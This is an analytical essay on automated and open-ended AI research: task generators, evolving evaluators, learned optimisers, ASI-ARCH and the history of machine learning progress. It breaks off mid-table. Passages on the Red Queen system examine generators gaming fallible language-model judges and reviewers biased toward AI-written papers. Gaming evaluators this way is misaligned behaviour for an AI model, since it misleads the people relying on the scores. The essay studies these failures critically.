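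| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 14 | 82 |

Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, so the middle column partly measures whether the language model's judgments matched theirs. The last column is better evidence because it counts all tasks, including repeats that the language model steered OMNI away from. OMNI still learned more tasks in total, presumably because skills from the varied tasks carried over.

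They also replaced the language model with a perfect judge that followed their own definition, and the results were almost the same. The language model therefore judged nearly as well as possible, but the task was easy. Recognising that a seventh piece of wood is less interesting than a new tool takes much less judgment than recognising which of two unfamiliar research problems will lead to useful results.

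### Problems written as code

OMNI mostly chose from lists of tasks that people had drawn up. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write the tasks as well. One model reads a few tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed, and describes a new one in ordinary language. Another turns the description into a program that builds the simulated world, rewards progress and checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five attempts to fix it.

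A language model then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. A robot trains on the tasks that remain, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the program can revise the task, for example by making it easier. Tasks the robot still can't learn go into the archive as failures, so that later proposals can avoid the same difficulty.

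In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot crossed it by building on what it had learned from the moving segments. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later tasks with platforms. Over the whole run, the robot completed 16 tasks and failed six, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting.

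Describing tasks in code removes the limit that stopped the first POET. A general programming language can express any computable problem, so the range of tasks it can describe is unlimited in principle. In practice, Faldor and colleagues confined the system to one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions, and they acknowledge that the simulator limits what the system can invent.

Removing either the archive or the judgment of interest significantly narrowed the range of tasks, as measured by how much of a map of task descriptions they covered. These comparisons used only three runs per method and assumed that the robot could learn every task instead of training it. A separate demonstration run of 200 iterations made the same assumption. Its tasks ranged from kicking balls past moving obstacles to fetching objects from other rooms. The run shows that the language model could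 keep proposing varied tasks, but not that an agent could keep learning them.

Five shorter runs did include training. To measure them, Faldor and colleagues added a condition to ANNECS, so that a task counts only if a language model rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. This count kept rising for as long as their resources allowed them to run the system, and it rose significantly faster than in the versions without the archive or without the judgment of interest. But a language model had also selected the tasks for interest, so any blind spot in the model's judgment would affect both the selection and the measure.

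The check for success was also imperfect. The model that writes the world also writes the code that checks whether the robot has succeeded, so Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the robots' attempts. Their verdicts agreed with the code's 72.7% of the time, so the count of solved tasks may include some failures and leave out some successes.

### Evaluators that evolve

OMNI's judge stays the same however much the agents improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, published in June 2026, lets the judge change too. The evolving code reviewer in the DeepSWE experiment by Iacob and colleagues was one such judge. The system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

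The obvious danger is that agents and judges drift together towards work that pleases the judge and nobody else. The system guards against this by dividing the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades all the agents' work, so that their scores remain comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search also develops rival evaluators and tests them on cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
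3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on those cases.
4. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing scores from two judges would be misleading. It keeps the agents themselves.

Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy, so that a short lucky streak isn't enough for one to take over. The estimate is a low percentile of a Beta distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a success rate. With the 5th percentile, an evaluator that was right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 64%, while one that was right in 80 of 100 gets about 73%.

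In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the problem instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot to walk, and in later epochs the robot faced a growing obstacle. The researchers then tested the agents on an unfamiliar goal, jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. This resembles the walker that learned to stand up because of the stumps, although here people planned the sequence.

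The system is most attractive for work that has no automatic score, such as writing scientific papers. An experiment on paper writing compared a search that used a fixed evaluator with one in which the writer and the reviewer evolved together. Four AI reviewers then judged papers by the writers that the two searches had produced using similar resources.

| AI reviewer | Accepted from fixed-evaluator search | Accepted from Red Queen search |
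|---|---|---|
| Existing reviewer by Sakana | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the hyperagents work | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from Red Queen search | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four reviewers accepted the new writer's papers at a higher rate, so it wasn't just exploiting the quirks of its own reviewer, although the difference for the Sakana reviewer is too small to mean much. Acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 2% to 81% depending on the reviewer. No human reviewed any of the papers. The writer became better at satisfying several language-model reviewers, but it may or may not have done better science.

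In a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, the result depended on the choice of judges. The best proof-writing agent from the Red Queen search averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a hand-designed system at 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader out of the panel, the agent scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

### When the judge is narrow or easy to fool

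In the paper-writing experiment, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A search guided by such a reviewer can raise its score by making its papers sound more like a language model wrote them.

Iacob and colleagues corrected this bias by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier ones had accepted. These papers became test cases when a new reviewer took over. The resulting reviewer accepted 29–31% of AI-written papers and 32% of the papers in the human dataset, of which the original human reviewers had accepted half. Its accuracy on the human decisions was 80%, somewhat below that of the more lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good. Nobody independently measured the quality of the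 AI-written papers, so the correction could have replaced a bias in favour of AI writing with one against it.

A generator can game a judge without intending to deceive it, if the generator makes many proposals and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that 10% of proposed problems are worthwhile, and that the judge accepts 90% of these and 20% of the rest. It accepts 27% of all proposals, and a third of those are worthwhile. If the share of worthwhile proposals then falls to 1%, the judge still accepts about 21% of all proposals, but only 4% of those are worthwhile. The number of accepted problems has fallen by less than a quarter, even though the number of worthwhile ones among them has fallen by 90%.

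A steadily rising count like OMNI-EPIC's therefore can't rule out that a system is running out of worthwhile problems, unless the judge's error rate is known. The original ANNECS avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on a judge. But it would also count the silverware arrangements if each was hard enough to need some practice.

Narrow taste causes the opposite error, rejecting good problems instead of letting in bad ones. Suppose a valuable stepping stone looks so odd that a typical judge has only a 10% chance of keeping it. If ten judges have independent tastes, there is a 65% chance that at least one keeps it, but if all ten are copies that always agree, the chance is still 10%. Picbreeder had hundreds of registered users, each of whom could publish an image that others found dull, while OMNI-EPIC has the same model judge every new task.

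Faldor and colleagues partly counter this by showing the task generator only a few related tasks at a time, picked around a random point in the archive. They suggest that incomplete knowledge may help creativity, as it can for human scientists and artists. They also think the model's judgements of what is interesting could extend beyond its training data as the archive fills with new discoveries, but they leave this for future research. They searched online for the generated environments and found no copies, which is some evidence against simple repetition but doesn't show that the model would identify a valuable problem of a kind that people had never written about.

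Testing evaluators against known answers, as the Red Queen system does, makes them harder to fool but doesn't necessarily widen the range of work they rate highly. For papers, the known answers are past decisions by human reviewers. A rival evaluator that favored a paper those reviewers had wrongly rejected would score lower for it and be less likely to replace the current one. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such data may limit how good an evaluator can become, which is one reason they added the extra test cases, but those cases only reward an evaluator for rejecting more papers.

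## AI-generating algorithms and automated searches for learning methods

POET generates obstacle courses, but people designed the walker's network and the rule that trains it. Jeff Clune, who helped develop POET, proposed in 2019 that programs should search for these too. His paper *AI-GAs* describes an AI-generating algorithm, a program that would start from something simple and eventually produce general AI, which he defines roughly as AI at least as smart as people.

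### Clune's proposal

An AI-generating algorithm would do three jobs, which Clune calls pillars:

1. Search for the learner's architecture.
2. Search for its learning algorithm, the rule by which it changes with experience.
3. Generate the environments it learns in, as POET does for walkers.

A search for a learning algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns, based on its results across many tasks. The outer loop might look for starting weights that let ordinary training learn a new task in a few steps. It might also train a network with memory until it can learn new tasks by updating that memory while its weights stay fixed. Clune compares this with evolution, a slow outer loop that produced brains able to learn quickly.

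Generating environments requires a way to tell useful ones from useless ones. Clune thinks selecting directly for intelligence would be futile, just as nobody could breed bacteria into people by selecting on IQ tests, because every bacterium would fail. He suggests rewarding an environment if agents trained in other environments learn it faster than untrained agents do and still have something to learn there. The first condition favours problems that share some structure with earlier ones over problems that are merely hard. He offers this as a starting point for experiments and doubts that any of his ideas will work as they stand.

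Clune calls the alternative the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and somebody later combines them. He lists nearly 60 candidate blocks, from attention to planning, and asks how many more are still undiscovered. Blocks that work well alone may interfere with each other, and combining dozens of them could take a large team many years, while the incentives in research favor small teams that publish often.

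Clune also argues from history. For decades, computer vision relied on edge and texture detectors that people designed by hand. Around 2012, networks that learned their own features started to outperform these detectors, and Clune expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. But people still designed the architectures and training rules of those networks. The example shows that learning can replace some hand-designed parts, but it is weaker evidence that learning can replace all of them.

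### The cost of the outer loop

Clune's other main argument is that an AI-generating algorithm must be possible because evolution has already produced general intelligence. This doesn't show that anyone has enough computing power to run one. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and artificial versions also need a lot because the outer loop has to run the whole inner loop to test each candidate.

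If training one learner takes ten hours on one chip, an outer loop that tests 10,000 learning rules on 20 tasks each needs two million chip-hours, or about 228 years on a single chip. Clune accepts that the shortage of computation currently favours the manual approach. He expects computation to get cheaper and researchers to work out what made evolution effective and reproduce it with far less computation. He thinks an AI-generating algorithm is more likely to produce general AI first, but he is very uncertain.

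Researchers usually reduce the compute a search needs by testing candidates on small models and short runs. The search then finds methods that work in those settings but may not work elsewhere.

### Starting from human knowledge

With pretrained language models, the outer loop no longer has to rediscover language, programming or basic mathematics. In 2019 Clune had already suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it could make tasks out of real images, videos and textbooks. His later work on OMNI and the Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, using language models to judge problems or write code. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) repeats his argument that learned solutions replace hand-designed ones, but applies it to the programs that surround an existing language model.

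Language models also complicate Clune's case against the manual approach. People designed the transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, and made great progress by training it on more text, without first combining dozens of separate blocks. Clune had allowed that a few blocks might be enough. He thought learning everything from a few simple principles would resemble his own approach more than the manual one.

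Using a language model to propose learning methods makes discoveries harder to interpret, because the model may only reproduce a known method from its training data. A search that starts from empty programs and arrives at the same method must have found it.

### Learning algorithms from simple mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), researchers at Google searched for learning algorithms with almost no machine learning built into the search. Each candidate was a program with one function to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The functions contained only simple mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. An evolutionary algorithm started from empty programs. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion.

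The search nevertheless found neural networks trained by gradient descent, using data that other small networks had labelled. The researchers then tried a harder task, distinguishing two kinds of small photograph, and ran about 10,000 processes for five days. The best program classified 84.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed network. It also beat that network on three image collections that the search had not used.

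In other experiments, the search started from an existing algorithm and adapted it to the task. When the algorithm had to avoid memorising the training data, the search added something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the task required faster learning, it made the learning rate shrink over time.

People already knew all of these methods, but none of them was on the search's list of operations, so this is good evidence that evolution can find kinds of method its designers didn't supply. They had still fixed the division into setting up, predicting and learning, and the networks the search found were much simpler than the leading ones of 2020.

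### The Lion optimiser

Google researchers and a colleague at UCLA searched a narrower space in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their candidates were programs for an optimiser, and evolution started from a version of Adam. The search cost about 3,000 days of computing on single TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It led to Lion, which has three steps:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

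w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

As before, w is a weight, g is the slope of the loss and η is the learning rate. The symbol m stands for the running average of past slopes, and λ sets how strongly the rule shrinks large weights. The sign function gives 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so Lion uses only the sign of c. If η is 0.001, λ is zero and two weights have c values of 0.002 and −5, both weights move by 0.001, in opposite directions. If the step were proportional to c, the second weight would move 2,500 times as far as the first.

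Lion stores one running average for each weight, while Adam stores two. At four bytes per number, this saves four gigabytes of memory on a model with a billion weights.

Lion, though found by a search on small tasks, also worked on much larger ones. It reduced the computation needed to train image-generating diffusion models by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models it performed about as well as Adam or better, and Google adopted it for predicting clicks on search adverts. The researchers also found that its advantage grew with the number of examples per training step, and that in some cases the improvement was small or not statistically significant. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jumps of the sign function can prevent some models from settling on a solution, and a later variant smooths them.

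Lion is more a useful variant than a new kind of optimiser. Researchers had published optimisers that used the sign of the gradient, with and without momentum, years earlier. Lion is unusual because it mixes the gradient and the running average in one proportion to compute the step and in another to update the average. People also contributed to its final form by simplifying the program that the evolutionary search had produced.

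A later evolutionary search also produced an optimiser with sign-based steps, though it kept some of Adam's scaling. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as independent evidence that such steps work, but the evidence is less independent than it seems because the search's designers already knew about Lion. Their optimiser also discounts past gradients faster than Adam normally does. This may suit the search's 500-step runs, and the designers acknowledge that longer training needs a separate test.

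### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. Most hand-designed learning rules have the agent predict how much reward it will get and favour actions that turn out better than predicted. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses a search to determine what else the agent should predict.

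The agent chooses actions and also outputs two sets of numbers with no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of play as input and sets targets for the agent's outputs. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to those targets, so the meta-network acts as the learning rule. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

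The researchers searched for a rule on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. The resulting rule outperformed the best hand-designed rules on those games and published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search. A second search, on 103 environments, produced a rule that did better on other unfamiliar tasks. Rules from simple grid worlds transferred less well. The choice of environments therefore affects how general a discovered rule is, as Clune's third pillar would suggest, but people still chose the environments in this experiment.

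Some of what the search found was new. The agent's extra numbers came to signal important events, such as large rewards, before they happened, and they carried information that ordinary reward predictions lacked. But the rule also used later predictions as targets for earlier ones, as people had done in reinforcement learning since the 1980s. People had also specified that the agent would learn by moving its outputs towards targets, and had kept a standard reward prediction among those outputs. Within that scheme, the search found new things to predict, which makes the rule the best candidate here for a method that people had not already invented.

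### Do architecture discoveries grow with computation?

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported 106 new state-of-the-art architectures in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They also claimed to have found the first scaling law for scientific discovery, in which the number of breakthroughs grows in proportion to the computation used.

ASI-ARCH searched for new linear-attention architectures. In ordinary attention, a language model compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, an existing design of this kind. One language-model agent proposed and coded changes, another trained the modified model and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results. The agents could also consult notes from nearly 100 human-written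 papers.

The score for each architecture was an average of three parts:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + a language model's grade]

Here σ is a function that keeps very large improvements from dominating the score. The grade covered qualities such as novelty and complexity.

Only the 106 discoveries remained after several rounds of selection. Model size is the number of weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.

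| Stage | Architectures | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Beat DeltaNet on loss and tests | 1,350 | 20 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Retrained at a larger size | About 400 | 340 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Counted as discoveries | 106 | 340 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Trained for longer | 5 | 340 million | 15 billion tokens |

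The whole process took 20,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, or about 189 hours per discovery. Liu and colleagues plotted the number of discoveries against computing time and got a roughly straight line.

A running count of successes is a straight line whenever a constant share of attempts succeeds, whatever counts as a success. The graph therefore shows that the success rate did not fall much during one run. That would be encouraging evidence on the rate question if every success were a distinct and useful idea, but there are several reasons to doubt that every one was.

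The standard for success was fairly low. About 76% of the first attempts beat DeltaNet, which suggests that almost any reasonable addition helped. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which seems to describe the same search, also reports 1,773 rounds, but it gives 105 as the number of architectures that surpassed DeltaNet and does not call them state of the art.

Some architectures may also have passed the selection by chance. The small models answered only 500 questions per test, which gives a random error of about two percentage points on each test and 0.8 on the average of seven. DeltaNet and its improved version, Gated DeltaNet, differed by less than 0.4 points at this size. Results also changed with model size. The lead of the HyenaMAFR architecture over Gated DeltaNet shrank from 4.1 points in the small model to 1.3 in a larger one, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.5.

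The published list includes SpectralContextMixer, which the selection rule should have removed because it did worse than DeltaNet as a small model on both loss and tests. AdaptiveTokenRouter and HybridFlowNet, also on the list, have identical losses to four decimal places at both sizes, which suggests a duplicate or a mistake.

The longer runs are better evidence. In them, the five finalists averaged 48.2% to 48.5% on the tests, compared with 47.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 47.8% for Mamba2, the strongest of the older architectures. The gains are real but small, and the models tested were far smaller than leading language models.

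*ASI-ARCH does this hold up*, a LessWrong post, objects that one straight line is a local trend, that the language model's grades might reward persuasive descriptions, and that the winners are piles of familiar components. LessWrong's moderators marked the post as low quality, but readers can check its claims against the paper. Liu and colleagues show no test of the grades against human judgment, and all five finalists are different ways of deciding how much to use each of several processing paths. The full list includes the similarly named FusionGate-X, FusionGate-XL, FusionGate-XR and FusionGateX.

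Liu and colleagues contrast ASI-ARCH with older architecture searches, which could only combine parts that people had supplied. ASI-ARCH's agents could write any code, but the search favoured small changes to successful designs. After an initial period of broader exploration, each new architecture modified one of the ten highest scorers. The system rejected proposals that were too similar to earlier ones, but it measured similarity by comparing the agents' stated motivations, so a familiar design with a new explanation could pass. The 106 discoveries therefore look more like variants of one kind of architecture than separate breakthroughs.

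### Companies built on these ideas

Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. Its co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who had led research on open-endedness at Google DeepMind. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes the company's aim of reaching superintelligence through AI that improves itself using "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later.

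Its chief executive, Richard Socher, doesn't count asking one AI to improve another as self-improvement, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. For him, the system has to come up with ideas, implement them and check them automatically, and recognise its own shortcomings.

The company's first published results are more modest. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up code for graphics chips. The system chooses its own experiments but works towards a target objective. The benchmarks don't measure whether the system is getting better at research, or whether it would keep finding new things without a target.

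Good results on such benchmarks don't necessarily require new ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record times in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training had become 31 times faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0 and newly invented ones a factor of 1.6. Invention became more common, though, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of those set from January 2025 to March 2026.

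Socher made a stronger claim in July, when Recursive announced a $410 million agreement to use Amazon's cloud computing. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* quotes him saying that the system can outperform "years of human optimization" and that this advantage will compound. The first statement is the company's description of its existing results, and the second is a forecast.

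Clune warned in 2019 that an AI-generating algorithm might make a sudden leap that its creators didn't expect, and that the AI it produced would be less likely to share their values than one people had built piece by piece. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he explains that he believes somebody will invent self-improving AI regardless and that its benefits will probably outweigh the risks, so he wants to help it go well.

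Discovery Loop has a similar starting point but doesn't describe its work as open-ended. Its founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Le worked on both AutoML-Zero and Lion. They plan to run thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with machine learning and using the results to improve their own technology. They then want to work on problems such as developing better medicines and cheaper solar energy, and they believe their approach can solve any learning loop in science or engineering that has "measurable outcomes". As of August 2026, the company had reported no results on its website.

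## Whether machine learning progress depends on unplanned stepping stones

Recursive and Discovery Loop both expect programs to advance machine learning by working towards measurable targets. How reasonable this is depends partly on how researchers made the field's large advances. If they did so by improving a score that already measured the right thing, automated search should be able to do the same. But if the crucial ideas came from people working on something else, a search aimed at better AI might never have tried them.

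### From video games to language models

The table traces one line of work that led to today's language models. The last column is a judgment about what people could have known at the time.

| Step | Date | Original purpose | Would someone aiming at general AI have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 1970s | Graphics for games and films | No, though researchers wanted similar hardware by the 1980s |
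| Attention | 2014 | Translating long sentences | Possibly, as one idea among many |
| Transformer | 2017 | Better translation with less training | Probably not as a first choice |
| GPT | 2018 | Language tasks with few labelled examples | Yes, and a company with that aim did |

Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor carries out instructions largely one after another, while a graphics processor (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Chip makers developed GPUs for games and film graphics, and researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s, as Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery*. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

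Nobody in the 1970s would have tried to reach general AI by improving video games. But by the early 1980s neural-network researchers were arguing that they needed massively parallel hardware, and over the following years several groups built neural-network chips. Without a consumer market, these groups couldn't afford to keep developing them. It was people buying video games who paid for parallel hardware, the stepping stone the researchers had correctly identified. In Stanley and Lehman's usual examples, by contrast, nobody recognises the stepping stone until afterwards.

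Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 to improve machine translation. Translation networks at the time squeezed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, so they did badly on long sentences. With attention, the network takes a new weighted average of the information about all the original words for each word it writes. To write the French *chat* when translating "the black cat", it might give "cat" a weight of 0.9, "black" 0.07 and "the" 0.03. Someone planning how to build general AI in 2013 might well have included attention, which psychologists had long studied in people, but would hardly have singled out this mechanism.

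In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google proposed the Transformer, which kept attention and dropped the part of the network that read a sentence word by word. A GPU could then process all the words of a training sentence at once. The Transformer beat earlier systems at translating English into German and French, with much less training. Its inventors hoped to use it for images and sound too, but translation was their main test.

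General AI became an explicit aim with OpenAI, which in 2018 trained a Transformer called GPT to predict the next word in a large collection of books. OpenAI's immediate aim was to do well on tasks with few labelled examples, such as answering questions about a text. It then deliberately scaled the method up to GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. But in those years OpenAI and DeepMind, the best-known laboratories aiming at general AI, put much of their effort into programs that played games.

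Most of this lineage came from people with other goals, as one would expect from the 2015 book. But it doesn't support working without objectives, because every step had one, such as faster graphics for chip makers or higher scores for translation researchers. The history is more like POET, in which each agent practises on its own course and sometimes proves useful on another. Like the book's examples, this lineage stands out because it succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often such transfers happen.

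### Ideas that lost because of their hardware

Hooker says that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is the neural network. In 1963 researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight affects the error, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Researchers built image-recognition networks of a modern kind in 1982 and trained them with backpropagation in 1989. The field took roughly three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors that were bad at multiplying tables of numbers.

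Software also played a part. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems of hand-written logical rules but were cumbersome for writing neural networks.

This episode resembles the hard maze more closely than anything in the Transformer's history. Deep networks performed poorly on the computers of 1990, however good the idea was, and anyone who judged research directions by their current results had reason to drop them. The idea survived because some researchers kept working on it anyway. The repeated invention of backpropagation also suggests that the field is an unreliable archive, from which a good idea can effectively disappear.

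Hooker thinks the problem may be getting worse, because chip makers now design chips specifically for today's neural networks. She cites 2019 work on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so companies built chips for methods that already had customers. Methods that shrink existing networks also ran badly on these chips, but Hooker expected designers to fix that because many companies wanted to use those methods, a demand that doesn't exist for an unfamiliar kind of network. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which could lose out to Transformers because current hardware suits Transformers better.

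But capsule networks might have failed on any hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to find out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her account is much stronger for neural networks, which eventually got suitable hardware, than for ideas that still lack it.

### The case for following one score

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR analysed, shows how much progress people can make by optimizing a single number. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy published code that trained a language model with 124 million weights in about 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants must reach the same loss, 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, in less time on the same hardware. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes. In June, according to a post by Yiping Wang (2026), Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34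 seconds, which is about 35 times faster than Karpathy's original run.

METR sorted the records by how non-obvious the idea was.

| Depth | Example |
|---|---|
| Shallow | Switching to a newly released attention library, which gave a 30% speedup |
| Moderate | Changing the number of examples per training step in three phases |
| Deep | Storing extra information for pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | Muon, a new optimiser |

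Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes added a further factor of only about 1.5. The average record improved on the previous one by less than 5%. Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture, later ones from changes to attention and to how the GPUs shared the work, and the most recent ones often from changes to the optimiser or the low-level code.

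The speedrun is a narrow contest, but it produced Muon, a training method that has been useful outside it. Ordinary momentum can push a table of weights strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens this out before each step. Two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were later trained with it. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), reported that the cost of training a model at least as good as the full-sized GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, and that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper chips and better data also contributed.

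*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before it started falling again. The stall therefore did not mean that the contestants had run out of ideas or needed a different objective. The list of records also leaves out failures. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work. Two leading contributors said most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

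Contestants also drew heavily on outside research, as METR's figures on imported ideas showed. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that trying to improve a score can help people find and combine useful ideas from a varied literature, but weaker evidence that pursuing one score could have produced that literature.

Scaling laws support planned progress in another way. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the amount of computation used to train it, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this one to small modern Transformers:

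loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is the number of FLOPs, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The formula gives a loss of 4.70 for 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 4.16 for ten times as many. Each further tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above 1.9. A laboratory with such a curve can buy more computation and predict roughly what loss it will reach, so it doesn't have to search for the next step.

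### A few changes that mattered more at scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had made training more efficient. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If an old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach some loss and a new method needs 10¹⁷, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Researchers had usually treated this gain as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the amount of computation.

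Researchers first took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes helped modestly. A better way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, the AdamW optimiser improved it by 1.67 over simple gradient descent, and different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, so the value of a component depended on which others it was combined with.

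They then trained models of many sizes and compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017 and read text one word at a time. The Transformer's lead grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at the easier of two loss targets to 29 at the harder one. Extending the curves to a typical large training budget of 2023 gave these results:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
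|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains multiply to roughly 3,360, so each change's share of the total is calculated from the logarithm of its gain. The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88%.

These are extrapolations, and the 2023 computing budget was tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. If the gap between the two curves' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in these checks. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might improve them and lower the total. However, the total could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a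 constant gain of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, which grew with computation.

Data may matter more than these figures suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and tested the results on simple question-answering tasks. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model designs gave a gain of 3.7. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers. They also suspect that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure.

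This affects how well the field's history can be used to estimate the rate of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that differ only in how much computation goes into them. The series seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. One old invention and increasing computation can therefore produce a curve that looks like steady discovery. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly warns that estimates of software progress may mostly reflect better data and a few scale-dependent changes.

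### When the better method loses the small experiment

A small experiment can be misleading when a method's benefit grows with scale. Suppose an established method has a loss of 2 + C^(−0.05) and a new one has a loss of 2 + 1.1 × C^(−0.08), where C is the computation used, in multiples of the small experiment.

| Method | Loss at 1× | Loss at 10× | Loss at 100× | Loss at 10,000× |
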